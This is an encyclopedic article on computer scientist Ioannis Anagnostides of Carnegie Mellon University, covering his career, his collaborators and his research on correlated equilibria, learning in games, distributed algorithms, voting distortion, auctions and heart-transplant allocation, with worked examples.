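# Ioannis Anagnostides: career and research in computational game theory

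## From Athens to Carnegie Mellon: education, collaborators and current role

Ioannis Anagnostides is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh who works on computational game theory. Game theory studies situations where each participant's result depends on what the others do, as in auctions, card games or traffic. Its classic theorems establish that such situations have stable outcomes, called equilibria. Computational game theorists study whether anyone could find one. They work out how many steps an algorithm needs, and whether participants who only adjust to past results would reach an equilibrium.

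### Career

Anagnostides graduated from the National Technical University of Athens (NTUA) before moving to CMU for a doctorate. His earliest papers listed on dblp, a computer science bibliography, date from 2020 and cover simple auctions, learning from noisy data and two-player games.

His doctoral advisor is Tuomas Sandholm, a professor of computer science who founded and directs CMU's Electronic Marketplaces Laboratory. Sandholm's research combines artificial intelligence, economics and operations research. The two released their first joint paper as a preprint in November 2021. In a short biography accompanying two recorded conference talks on Underline, Anagnostides says his interests lie mostly at "the interface between machine learning and game theory".

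According to a footnote in Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, he did part of his work on that paper at Google DeepMind, which employs two of his coauthors. He also reviewed submissions to the 2025 ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC) as a member of its programme committee.

*The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) lists CMU as Anagnostides's only affiliation in its latest version, dated 17 November 2026. His Google Scholar profile described him as a PhD student in spring 2026, as does the undated membership entry on the Econometric Society's *Ioannis Anagnostides* page. None of these records mentions a thesis defence or later appointment.

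### Collaborators

Every paper on Anagnostides's dblp page has at least one coauthor. The order of names is a poor guide to who did what, because many teams in this field list names alphabetically, which usually puts his first.

Sandholm is Anagnostides's most frequent coauthor and had worked on 13 of his 23 conference papers by May 2024. Gabriele Farina, who finished a CMU doctorate in 2023 and is now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had coauthored 11. Brian Hu Zhang, who later also moved from CMU to MIT, had coauthored only one of the 23 but has since become a regular collaborator, with three joint papers at EC in 2026 alone.

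Ioannis Panageas of the University of California, Irvine, is also an NTUA graduate. He and Anagnostides had co-authored seven conference papers by May 2024, three of them without Sandholm. Two of those three concern teams of players who face a common adversary.

Anagnostides has also worked with Vincent Conitzer and Emanuel Tewolde on research about players who forget what they once knew. The three wrote a 2026 paper with Zhang, Panageas and Sandholm about a learning method called regret matching.

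Constantinos Daskalakis of MIT, who helped establish how hard Nash equilibria are to compute, co-wrote the November 2021 preprint with Anagnostides, Farina, Sandholm, Noah Golowich and Maxwell Fishelson. The same group, with Zhang in place of Fishelson, wrote two papers on correlated equilibria in the autumn of 2026.

### Where the papers appear

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, so a list of venues shows fairly well which communities a researcher addresses. The counts below combine the CSAuthors bibliography *Ioannis Anagnostides*, which runs to the end of 2025, with five papers from the EC 2026 programme and one ICLR paper from ML Anthology's *Zhang, Brian Hu* page.

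| Venue | What its community publishes | To end of 2025 | Including 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Machine learning, from theory to applications | 8 | 8 |
| EC | Algorithms and economics: auctions, markets, equilibria | 4 | 9 |
| ICML | Machine learning | 3 | 3 |
| ICLR | Machine learning, with roots in neural networks | 2 | 3 |
| AAAI | Artificial intelligence in general | 3 | 3 |
| STOC | Theory of computing across all its branches | 2 | 2 |
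| DISC | Distributed computing: many machines, no central control | 2 | 2 |
| SAGT | Algorithmic game theory | 2 | 2 |
| ITCS, SOSA, AISTATS, PODC | New ideas in theory; simpler algorithms and proofs; statistics and learning; distributed computing | 1 each | 1 each |

That makes at least 36 conference papers. The CSAuthors page lists at least 47 papers by 2025, but it counts some preprints separately from their published versions. Three preprints from late 2025 became 2026 conference papers, two at EC and one at ICLR, and each appears once in the table. The table omits two journal articles that extend conference papers. The PODC entry is only a brief announcement of a result that DISC published in full the same year.

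The distributed-computing papers all date from 2021 and 2022. Ten of the 36 papers appeared in 2022, the first full year of his collaboration with Sandholm, and most of those ten are about learning in games. The five EC papers from 2026 cover zero-sum games, equilibrium refinements and online advertising.

### Heart transplants and automated bidding

Some of his 2026 work starts from the problem of assigning donor hearts to patients. A donor heart stays usable only briefly, so someone must assign it at once, without knowing which hearts will arrive next week. The US system sorts waiting patients into six tiers. The body that runs it is considering a replacement that scores each patient by a fixed weighted sum of medical and geographic features.

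Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation*, look for a rule for matching hearts to patients that accounts for how each choice affects later matches. Two of the five authors are heart surgery researchers at the Medical University of South Carolina. In the paper's small example, one patient has blood type AB and the other type O. A type O heart arrives first and suits either patient, followed by a type A heart that suits only the AB patient. A rule that picks the best immediate match gives the first heart to the AB patient, wastes the second, and scores 10. Giving the first heart to the O patient and the second to the AB patient scores 19.

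Their policy scores each possible match by the life-years it should add, minus a "potential", a learned penalty for taking that patient off the list. To learn the penalty, the team first works out the best matches for past periods, knowing every arrival. It then trains the potential so that the patient chosen in hindsight ranks above every other patient available at that moment. The historical record contains only one sequence of arrivals, so the team creates as many training sequences as it needs by shuffling the arrival times while keeping each patient's medical course intact.

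The best version reached 95% of the hindsight optimum, a strong result for a policy with no knowledge of the future, though it comes from simulations on historical records. Maximizing total life-years is an openly utilitarian goal, but the method allows other goals, including ones that give extra weight to disadvantaged groups.

It also needs predictions of how long each patient would live, which can mislead. Researchers usually grade these predictions by the concordance index, the share of patient pairs that a model puts in the right order. In *Aligning Data-Driven Predictors with Allocation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2026) imagine 100 candidates who would gain 1, 2, 3, ..., 100 units of benefit. A model ranks them correctly except that it puts the candidate who would gain least first. Its concordance is 0.98, far above the roughly 0.6 that real heart-transplant models reach,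 but following its ranking would give the only available heart to that candidate.

They prefer normalized discounted cumulative gain, a measure from web search that gives more weight to the top of the list. When only the first place counts, it equals the true benefit of the model's top choice divided by the best benefit available. In this example, that ratio is 1/100. Retraining existing models for this measure raised their scores by 50 to 100%. The paper estimates that this gain would add nearly 50,000 life-years a year in the US. That estimate calls for caution because it is based on 4,000 transplants a year and a median graft survival of 12 years, and in effect assumes that doubling the score doubles the life-years gained from every heart.

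In their 2026 advertising paper, Anagnostides and colleagues prove that competition between automated bidding programs can be chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference at the start grows until long-range prediction becomes hopeless. Many advertisers now use these programs instead of setting their own bids. The advertiser gives the program a target, such as a minimum value per dollar spent, and the program raises or lowers all of the advertiser's bids together. Earlier researchers had found that the bids of competing programs may never settle, but the cycles they found were orderly enough to forecast.

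The proof builds an artificial market whose bids imitate Chua's circuit, a simple electronic circuit famous for its chaos. Bidders in these markets push against each other, while parts of the circuit reinforce each other. The proof therefore adds a bidder whose bid level stays close to 3 minus that of an existing bidder, so that pushing against the new bidder helps the existing one. This market is delicate to construct, but when bids change in discrete steps, two bidders and two items are enough to produce chaos, provided the steps are large. Neither construction shows how often real ad markets behave this way.

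### Games, equilibria and regret

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard example "Bach or Stravinsky", in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach, the first earns 2 and the second earns 1. If both choose Stravinsky, the payoffs are reversed. If they go to different concerts, both earn nothing.

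A **Nash equilibrium** is a choice of strategies, made independently by the players, from which no player gains by changing alone. Both choosing Bach is one, and both choosing Stravinsky is another. In the third, each player picks their own favourite with probability 2/3. If the second player picks Bach a third of the time, the first expects 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 from Bach and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 from Stravinsky, and so has no reason to change the mix. The same is true of the second player. This outcome is poor because they choose differently five times in nine and each earns only 2/3 on average.

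A fair coin does better. Heads, both go to Bach; tails, both go to Stravinsky. Each now earns 3/2 on average. Someone told "Stravinsky" knows that the other person is going there too, so obeying earns at least 1 and disobeying earns 0. This is a **correlated equilibrium**, a concept that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974: a distribution over joint actions, drawn by a mediator who tells each player their part, such that nobody gains by disobeying. Formally, for every player *i* and every rule φ that replaces recommended actions with others,

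E[*u*ᵢ(φ(*a*ᵢ), *a*₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ)] ≤ 0,

where *u*ᵢ is the player's payoff, *a*ᵢ the recommended action and *a*₋ᵢ what the others do. An approximate version allows a small gain in place of the zero. Every Nash equilibrium meets the condition, but the coin toss is not a Nash equilibrium, because two people choosing independently cannot randomise and still always match.

A mediator's plan can stop being an equilibrium if players learn too much of it in advance. Anagnostides and colleagues add an earlier stage at which the first player may leave with 5/4. Entering is worth 3/2 on average under the coin toss, so the first player should enter. But if the mediator reveals the whole plan in advance, the first player can enter after hearing "Bach" and leave after hearing "Stravinsky". That earns 13/8 on average, which is more than 3/2, so the plan is no longer an equilibrium.

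Correlated equilibria also have a computational advantage. In a game small enough to write out as a table, the conditions above are linear inequalities, which standard software solves quickly. By contrast, nobody knows an efficient method for finding a Nash equilibrium in general, even with two players. In their November 2026 paper, Anagnostides and colleagues study whether this advantage holds in larger games.

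The remaining two ideas measure how well someone has played over many rounds. **Regret** is how much more a player would have earned with the best fixed action in hindsight. **Swap regret** is how much more they would have earned by consistently replacing each action with another of their choice. Three rounds of rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, separate the two:

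| Round | Opponent | Player | Result | After swapping rock and scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 1 | Paper, 1 |
| 2 | Paper | Rock | −1 | Scissors, 1 |
| 3 | Scissors | Scissors | 0 | Rock, 1 |
| Total | | | 0 | 3 |

The player earned 0 and would also have earned 0 by always playing rock, always playing paper or always playing scissors, so the regret is 0. But playing scissors wherever they played rock, and rock wherever they played scissors, would have earned 3, so the swap regret is 3. In a longer match the test is more restrictive, because the same replacement has to apply every time an action comes up.

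Swap regret and correlated equilibrium are connected because their definitions use the same replacement rule φ. If every player's average swap regret shrinks towards zero, the record of their joint play approaches a correlated equilibrium without a mediator. Low ordinary regret leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker notion in which a player must decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing the recommendation.

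## Early research on networks, voting and auctions

Regret and correlated equilibrium became Anagnostides's main subjects only after he joined CMU. The papers he wrote before or around the move are more varied. Most concern how well a group can solve a problem or reach a decision when its members share very little information. The papers on hybrid networks, voting and auctions below date from his time at NTUA.

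### Computing across a network

In distributed computing, many machines solve a problem about the network that connects them, such as finding its weakest point, although none has information about the whole network at the start. The standard model divides time into rounds. In each round every machine, or node, sends messages to its neighbours, receives theirs and can do unlimited calculation. Theorists count only the rounds needed for every node to compute its part of the answer, because communication is usually the bottleneck.

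Anagnostides wrote *Deterministic Distributed Algorithms and Lower Bounds in the Hybrid Model* (2021) with Themis Gouleakis, who was then at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken. The paper studies networks with two kinds of connection. In the hybrid model, neighbours can exchange messages of any length. Each node can also exchange short messages with nodes anywhere in the network, but with only about log *n* of them per round, where *n* is the number of nodes. Data centres that add optical switches to their ordinary wiring are a practical example.

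If 10,000 nodes are connected in a line and each must learn one fact from every other, local links alone need 9,999 rounds to carry a fact from one end to the other. Global messages alone also take roughly 10,000 rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, because each node can receive only a few facts at a time. Using both is faster. If the line is divided into 100 blocks of 100 nodes, the nodes in each block can together collect all 10,000 facts through global messages in about 100 rounds, then share them over local links in about 100 more. For *n* nodes, the total is on the order of √*n* rounds.

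The paper's main algorithm achieves this for any sparse network, meaning one with few links per node on average. After about √*n* rounds, every node has a complete map of the network and can solve any problem about it by itself. The hard part is that some nodes have far more links to report than others, so clusters of nodes first even out the load. The algorithm is deterministic, so it makes no random choices.

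For denser networks, the nodes first discard links in a way that roughly preserves distances. They can then estimate the distance between every pair of nodes, again in about √*n* rounds. If all links have the same length, the estimates can be made as close as desired; otherwise they may be too large by a factor of log *n*/log log *n*. Kuhn and Schneider already had a randomised algorithm that found exact distances in about the same time, so this method avoids randomness but is less accurate.

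For some tasks, the number of rounds depends heavily on what each node must know at the end. A minimum cut is the set of links with the smallest total weight whose removal splits the network in two. Finding a nearly minimum cut takes a number of rounds that grows like a power of log *n* if each node only has to know which side it is on, but at least about √*n* rounds if every node must know the whole cut.

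Another lower bound concerns the radius, the distance from the most central node to the node furthest from it. Finding it exactly takes at least about *n*^(1/3) rounds, even with randomness. The proof starts from two people who each hold a string of *k*² zeros and ones. To find out whether both have a 1 in the same position, they must exchange on the order of *k*² bits. Anagnostides and Gouleakis encode the strings as links in two halves of a network, connected by paths of length ℓ, so that the radius is smaller when the strings share a 1.

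For about ℓ/2 rounds, local messages do not help move information from one half to the other, so the global connections must carry the *k*² bits. They can carry only about *n* bits per round, so any algorithm needs at least about ℓ or *k*²/*n* rounds, whichever is smaller. Since the network has about *k*ℓ nodes, choosing *k* = *n*^(2/3) and ℓ = *n*^(1/3) makes both quantities *n*^(1/3). An earlier algorithm approximates the radius of a network with equal link lengths in about that many rounds, but computing the exact radius could take more.

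### Laplacian systems

Christoph Lenzen, who is thanked in the hybrid-network paper for pointing out a connection with "low-congestion shortcuts", became a coauthor of the follow-up, *Almost Universally Optimal Distributed Laplacian Solvers via Low-Congestion Shortcuts* (2021), with Anagnostides, Gouleakis, Bernhard Haeupler and Goran Zuzic. The paper uses these shortcuts to solve a type of equation that appears inside many fast network algorithms. The title page lists Anagnostides at CMU. His name comes first, but the author order was drawn at random.

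A Laplacian system is a set of linear equations built from a network. For three nodes in a row, with a link of weight 1 between neighbours, one such system is:

*x*₁ − *x*₂ = 1
−*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − *x*₃ = 0
−*x*₂ + *x*₃ = −1

If the links are one-ohm resistors, the right-hand side describes one unit of current entering at the first node and leaving at the third, and the unknowns are the voltages. One solution is (2, 1, 0), and adding the same number to all three voltages gives another. In the distributed version, each node starts with its own equation and must find its own voltage, and each link can carry only short messages in each round.

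Many distributed algorithms repeatedly divide the nodes into connected groups and have each group compute something simple, such as its smallest value. This can be slow if messages need many steps to cross a group. For example, if a group is a ring of 1,000 nodes, all linked to a hub outside the group, a message may need 500 steps to travel round the ring but only two through the hub. A **low-congestion shortcut** lets each group use extra links, such as those to the hub, so that its members are close together and no link serves too many groups at once. A network's shortcut quality, written SQ, measures how well this can work for the hardest division into groups, with lower values being better.

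The best earlier distributed Laplacian solver, by Forster and colleagues, did not fit this scheme because its groups overlap. Processing them in batches of groups that do not overlap can require many batches. For example, suppose each group in a 100 by 100 grid consists of one row and the column with the same number. No node belongs to more than two groups, but every two groups overlap, so each needs its own batch. Anagnostides and colleagues instead imagine several copies of the network stacked in layers, with links between the copies of each node, so that overlapping groups can use different layers. They prove that stacking barely worsens the shortcut quality, however many layers the solver needs.

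When the nodes know the network's layout in advance, the resulting solver takes

*n*^o(1) · SQ · log(1/ε)

rounds, where ε is the permitted error and *n*^o(1) is a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. The authors also prove that every correct algorithm needs at least about SQ rounds on the same network. This is why they call the solver "almost universally optimal": on every network, it is nearly as fast as any algorithm could be there.

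Forster and colleagues' solver takes about √*n* + *D* rounds, with the same extra factors, where *D* is the most steps needed to get between any two nodes. On some contrived networks, no algorithm can do much better. But in a network with a million nodes and *D* = 20 that can be drawn on a flat map without links crossing, √*n* + *D* is 1,020, while SQ is about 20, up to logarithmic factors.

If the nodes do not know the network's layout, the general bound contains some power of SQ instead of SQ itself, and full optimality requires better ways to build shortcuts. Adding a few global messages per node reduces the bound to *n*^o(1) · log(1/ε) rounds on any network, with no dependence on SQ.

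### How badly can an election go wrong?

A ranked ballot shows which candidate a voter prefers but not by how much. **Metric distortion** measures the damage this can do. It treats voters and candidates as points in a space, where distance stands for disagreement, and assumes that voters rank the candidates from nearest to furthest. The best candidate has the smallest total distance to the voters. A voting rule sees only the rankings, and its distortion is the largest possible value of

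(total distance to the winner) / (total distance to the best candidate)

over all elections and all positions that fit the ballots.

In a simple example, one candidate is at 0 and the other at 2, with half the voters at 0 and half at 1. The voters at 1 are equally far from both candidates, so they may all vote for the one at 2 and produce a tie. If that candidate wins, the average distance is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. For the other it is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, so the distortion is 3. No deterministic rule can guarantee less, because whichever candidate it picks in a tie, the voters might be placed so that the other's average distance is a third as large. In 2020 Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah found a rule whose distortion never exceeds 3.

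Real elections use other rules, such as plurality, where the candidate with the most first choices wins. Its distortion can reach 2*m* − 1 with *m* candidates. The single transferable vote (STV), in its single-winner form, repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and passes those ballots to the voters' next choices. Skowron and Elkind had shown that its worst-case distortion grows no faster than log *m* and at least as fast as √(log *m*). Their example for the lower bound needs a space with very many dimensions, whereas political scientists often describe voters with one or two, such as economic and social policy.

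In *Dimensionality, Coordination, and Robustness in Voting* (2021), Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos, all then at NTUA, prove that the distortion of STV is at most proportional to *d* log log *m*. Here *d* is the doubling dimension, which means that 2^*d* balls of half the radius are enough to cover any ball in the space. It is small on a line or a plane and grows with the number of independent directions. The paper is the full version of their AAAI 2022 paper "Dimensionality and Coordination in Voting: The Distortion of STV".

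Dimension matters because of how votes move. Suppose most voters are close to the best candidate. For STV to elect someone far away, these voters' support must drift outwards as their favourites drop out. In a space with few dimensions, many voters in a small area must have near neighbours. Let voter *i* lose their favourite, *a*, while a neighbour *j* still has a favourite *b* in the race. Since *j* prefers *b* to *a*, the triangle inequality gives

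dist(*i*, *b*) ≤ dist(*i*, *a*) + 2 dist(*i*, *j*).

So *i* has an option almost as close as the one they lost, and support moves outward slowly. With many dimensions, the voters can all be close to the best candidate but far from one another, and each elimination can move their support much further out.

For voters and candidates on a line, the team proves that STV's distortion is at most 15, however many candidates run. This bound is lower than plurality's worst case only when there are more than eight candidates, though the authors did not try to find the smallest possible constant. The log log *m* improvement also matters more in theory than in real elections, since with 16 candidates log₂ *m* is 4 and log₂ log₂ *m* is 2. The authors suspect that the log log *m* factor is unnecessary and that the true bound is proportional to *d*, but they can prove only that the distortion sometimes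 grows like √*d*.

The paper also contains an early result on learning, in a setting where voters choose one candidate each day, see the totals and may change their vote the next day. Anagnostides and colleagues give a simple procedure for trying out candidates, and it always leads the voters to one whose distortion is below a fixed constant. They leave open whether such a procedure could achieve a distortion of 3.

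### Auctions with one-bit answers

The same three authors had already worked together on auctions. *Sampling and Optimal Preference Elicitation in Simple Mechanisms* (Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos, 2022) extends their SAGT 2020 paper, "Asymptotically Optimal Communication in Simple Mechanisms". According to a footnote, Anagnostides did the work at NTUA.

In a Vickrey auction the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, which makes honest bidding the best strategy. With a million bidders and 32-bit bids, the auctioneer collects 32 million bits. In the version by Anagnostides and his coauthors, the auctioneer first holds the auction among a small random sample and announces the resulting price to everyone. Each bidder then replies with one bit, meaning in or out. If the sample has 99 bidders, about 2% of the million stay in on average. The auctioneer repeats the process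 with those who remain.

The average bidder sends only 1 + ε bits, where ε can be made as small as desired if there are enough bidders, and bidding honestly is still the best strategy. The minimum possible is one bit per bidder. The saving requires many bidders, because sampling 99 out of 100 would save almost nothing.

### Zero-sum games in 2020

Anagnostides worked on equilibrium computation before his doctorate. In October 2020, a year before Anagnostides's first preprint with Sandholm, he and Paolo Penna of ETH Zurich released two papers on zero-sum games. Both papers list an ETH Zurich student email address for Anagnostides and do not mention NTUA.

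In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. An obvious way to learn such a game is gradient descent/ascent, in which both players keep adjusting their strategies in whatever direction currently helps. This fails even when one player simply chooses *x* to minimize the product *xy* and the other chooses *y* to maximize it. The equilibrium is (0, 0), but players who start from (1, 0) with a step size of 0.5 move to (1, 0.5), then to (0.75, 1), and spiral outwards forever.

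An "optimistic" variant adds a simple forecast. Each player steps by twice the latest gradient minus the previous one:

*x*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁ − 2η*y*ₜ₋₁ + η*y*ₜ₋₂
*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + 2η*x*ₜ₋₁ − η*x*ₜ₋₂

where η is the step size. Daskalakis and colleagues had shown that this can cure the spiralling. Anagnostides and Penna (2020), in *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games*, use a tool from signal processing to find exactly which step sizes work. In the *xy* game the limit is 1/√3, or about 0.577, so a step size of 0.5 is safe. Oddly, only the size of η matters and not its sign: the players converge even if both step in the wrong direction.

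In this example *x* and *y* can be any numbers, but in an ordinary game a strategy is a list of probabilities. *Solving Zero-Sum Games through Alternating Projections* (Anagnostides and Penna, 2020) proves that when strategies can be any numbers, the optimistic method stops at the resting point nearest to its start. The paper's algorithm runs the method, moves the result to the nearest valid probabilities, and repeats. Alternating between two sets is an old technique of John von Neumann's for finding a point in both, which here is a Nash equilibrium.

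The algorithm comes within ε of equilibrium in roughly log²(1/ε) steps. Ignoring constants, an error of one in a million takes about 400 steps using base-2 logarithms, compared with a million for a well-known method whose step count grows like 1/ε. The proof covers games with a value of zero and an equilibrium that uses every action, so other games must be converted first. Linear programming could already solve zero-sum games quickly, but each of its steps takes more computation.

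In many older learning methods, only the average of the players' strategies approaches equilibrium, while the strategies keep cycling. In both 2020 papers, the strategies themselves converge. Anagnostides returned to the speed of such methods in a 2024 NeurIPS paper, which studies when about log(1/ε) steps are enough to get within ε of equilibrium.

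## Can players learn their way to equilibrium?

In the papers Anagnostides has co-written, the answer depends on the size of the game and the type of equilibrium. In games small enough to write out as a table, players who only adjust to past results reach a correlated equilibrium, and can do so much faster than older theory guaranteed. Learning can take exponentially long in larger games or when the goal is a Nash equilibrium. In autumn 2026, he and his coauthors proved that in some large games a correlated equilibrium is as hard to find as a Nash equilibrium, whether by learning or by any other method.

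### Learning with a forecast

If no player's average swap regret exceeds ε, the record of play is a correlated equilibrium with error at most ε, so play approaches equilibrium at least as fast as the players' swap regret shrinks. Against an opponent who may do anything, the best possible guarantee after *T* rounds is an average regret of about 1/√*T*. But players in a game often face other learners, who change their strategies gradually and are easier to predict.

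Many learning methods are versions of **follow the regularized leader** (FTRL). After *t* rounds, the player chooses the mix of actions *x* that maximizes

*x* · (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + ... + *u*ₜ) − *R*(*x*)/η.

Here *u*ₛ lists what each action would have earned in round *s*, *R* is a penalty that discourages relying on a single action, and η is the learning rate. The optimistic version counts the latest round twice, using it as a forecast of the next round. Suppose two actions would have earned 10 and 8 in total so far. With a common penalty called entropy and η = 1/2, the ordinary method plays the first action 73% of the time. If the last round's payoffs were 0 for the first action and 1 for the second, the optimistic method uses totals of 10 and 9 and plays the first action 62% of the time.

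The forecast is off only by the amount payoffs have changed since the last round. Payoffs change only when other players change their strategies, so forecasts are accurate when all players change their strategies slowly.

In the November 2021 preprint, which appeared at STOC 2022, Anagnostides, Daskalakis, Sandholm and others proved that when all players learn this way, total swap regret grows no faster than log⁴ *T*. The average is then at most about (log⁴ *T*)/*T*, which, ignoring constants, beats 1/√*T* only after about 200 billion rounds. At NeurIPS 2022, Anagnostides, Farina, Christian Kroer, Chung-Wei Lee, Haipeng Luo and Sandholm reduced log⁴ *T* to log *T*. Again ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 650 rounds at a rate of (log *T*)/*T*, compared with 10,000 at 1/√*T*.

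Their proof is also simpler. Each player's regret bound rises when the other players change their strategies and falls when the player changes their own. With a small learning rate, the decreases outweigh the increases across all players. But swap regret can never be negative, because the possible swaps include replacing every action with itself, which gains nothing. So the players cannot keep making large changes, or the sum of their bounds would eventually become negative.

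One obstacle is that methods for low swap regret run a separate learner for each action, and combining their outputs can be unstable. Suppose the learner for action 1 assigns probability 0.001 to switching to action 2, and the learner for action 2 assigns the same probability to the reverse switch. The combined strategy plays each action half the time. If the first learner's probability rises to 0.002, the share of action 1 drops from 1/2 to 1/3. The team therefore uses a **logarithmic barrier**, the penalty −Σ log *x*[*a*], which grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. It keeps each change small relative to the current probability, so a jump from 0.001 to 0.002 cannot happen in one round.

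The method also keeps the usual 1/√*T* guarantee if the other players stop cooperating. But its regret bound grows with the number of actions, which is a problem in large games.

### Lower bounds for learning

After *T* rounds of independent learning, the record of play is a mixture of only *T* joint strategies, and the players act independently in each. If no efficient algorithm can find an equilibrium that mixes so few such strategies, no efficient learners can reach one in *T* rounds.

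In *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria*, Anagnostides, Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to extensive-form games, which unfold as a tree of successive moves. Barring a major breakthrough in complexity theory, efficient learners in a tree with *N* nodes need at least about 2^√(log *N*) rounds before their average regret falls below a certain constant. In a game written as a table with *N* actions, about log *N* rounds are enough. For a million nodes or actions, the two formulas give 22 and 20, so the difference matters only in enormous games. The same argument gives a lower bound for optimistic learning in table games, but it grows even more slowly.

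A STOC 2025 paper by Anagnostides, Alkis Kalavasis and Sandholm gives evidence that in games with *n* actions, learners need nearly *n* rounds to reach a correlated equilibrium whose error is some power of 1/*n*. Its proof covers only a broad family of algorithms that combine sum-of-squares, a standard optimization technique, with a test for whether a candidate answer is correct.

Learning a Nash equilibrium can be far slower, even in **potential games**, where every player's gain from changing strategy equals the change in one shared function. Players who take turns improving keep raising that function, so they must eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium. In early 2026, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues proved in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* that FTRL can still take on the order of 2^(*m* log *m*) rounds to get close to an equilibrium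 when two players have *m* actions each. For *m* = 10, that is 10 billion rounds, ignoring constants. The result holds for every penalty that treats all actions alike, and for learning rates that stay constant or shrink more slowly than 1/*t*.

FTRL is slow here because it adds up the payoffs from every past round. If one action has beaten another by 1 in each of 1,000 rounds, the second needs another 1,000 rounds of opposite results to catch up. The game in the proof forces a long series of such reversals, and each must outweigh all the results before it.

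Fictitious play, which is FTRL with no penalty, can be even slower. With *n* players and two actions each, it can need on the order of 2^(2^*n*) rounds. For ten players, ignoring constants, that number has 309 digits.

Both bounds are consistent with the fast results above. In the same potential games, FTRL's average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium in about 1/ε² rounds. At the precision used in the two-player result, gradient descent, which reacts only to current payoffs, also gets close to a Nash equilibrium in a reasonable number of steps.

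In October 2026, the same four researchers studied whether FTRL always converges, using a version that moves continuously instead of in rounds. *Follow the Regularized Leader Does Not Converge in Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Patris and colleagues, 2026) shows that on some smooth functions, this version improves forever without approaching a point where improvement stops. In potential games with finitely many actions, however, the shared function is a polynomial, and they prove that FTRL with a squared-distance penalty does reach a Nash equilibrium.

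### Too many strategies

In an extensive-form game, a strategy is a complete plan that covers every decision the player might face. With 100 decision points and two choices at each, a player has 2^100 plans, or about 10^30. The linear program for correlated equilibria has an unknown for every combination of players' plans, so it is too large to write down. The classic swap-regret method, by Blum and Mansour, needs about *N*/ε² rounds for *N* strategies, which is also infeasible here.

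Peng and Rubinstein published better methods in 2024, as did Dagan, Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich. Both teams' methods need roughly (log *N*)^(1/ε) rounds. With 2^100 plans, that is 10,000 rounds for an error of 0.5 but 10^20 for an error of 0.1.

In *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) prove that a player in an extensive-form game with *d* possible endings may need a number of rounds exponential in a power of *d* to reduce swap regret to some power of 1/*d*. This holds for any learning algorithm, even with unlimited computing power, and doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture.

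In the game they use, a plan contains a long string of plus and minus signs, and the player earns more when the string agrees with one the environment has chosen. Two random strings agree in about half their positions, so exponentially many of them can act like unrelated actions. The player cannot prepare for a string that has not yet come up. The exponential growth starts late, since the proven exponent is proportional to *d*^(1/14), which reaches 10 only when the tree has 10^14 endings.

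This bound applies to players who need a guarantee against every sequence of payoffs. Someone who only wants to compute an equilibrium could use another method, so the team also studied equilibrium computation directly.

### Fixed sets and the hardness of correlated equilibria

**PPAD** is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. A problem is PPAD-hard if it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to the class, which makes the two problems equally hard.

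Such a proof seemed difficult for correlated equilibria, because mixing two of them gives another, and in May 2026 the team knew of no PPAD-hardness proof for a problem with that property. In the first version of their paper, dated 19 May, they therefore proved a different kind of result about **concave games**, in which each player picks a point from a continuous region and has a payoff that is concave in that choice. They showed that finding a correlated equilibrium in these games is at least as hard as finding the fixed point of a contraction, a map that brings all points closer together. This is weaker evidence of difficulty than PPAD-hardness, because contraction problems belong to a smaller class that may be easier.

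The PPAD result first appeared on 20 October, when the same six researchers posted a second paper, *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from the idea of a fixed point, which is a point that a function *f* maps to itself. A **fixed set** is a finite set in which every point is a weighted average of the images of points in the set. For example, *f*(*x*) = 1 − *x* on the numbers from 0 to 1 has only one fixed point, 0.5, but {0, 0.3, 1} is a fixed set. The images are 1, 0.7 and 0, and 0.3 is 30% of 1 plus 70% of 0.

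The link to equilibria is an "imitation game" with payoffs

*u*₁ = −‖*x* − *y*‖² and *u*₂ = −‖*y* − *f*(*x*)‖².

The first player wants to match *y*, and the second wants to match *f*(*x*). In a Nash equilibrium *x* = *y* = *f*(*x*), which is a fixed point. A player does best by choosing the average value of their target, given the recommendation they hear. So in a correlated equilibrium, each recommended *x* is an average of possible values of *y*, and each *y* is an average of values of *f*(*x*). The points that the mediator might recommend to the first player therefore form a fixed set, so an easy way to find correlated equilibria would also give an easy way to find fixed sets.

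It remains to show that fixed sets are hard to find. The proof slows *f* down by using

*f*_α(*x*) = (1 − α)*x* + α*f*(*x*),

which moves each point only a fraction α of the way to *f*(*x*). Suppose *k* points form a cycle under this map. Each step has length at most α, so the whole cycle has width at most *k*α. The steps around the cycle cancel out. But if *f* changes gradually, nearby points take nearly equal steps, so *f* must barely move any of them, and each is almost a fixed point.

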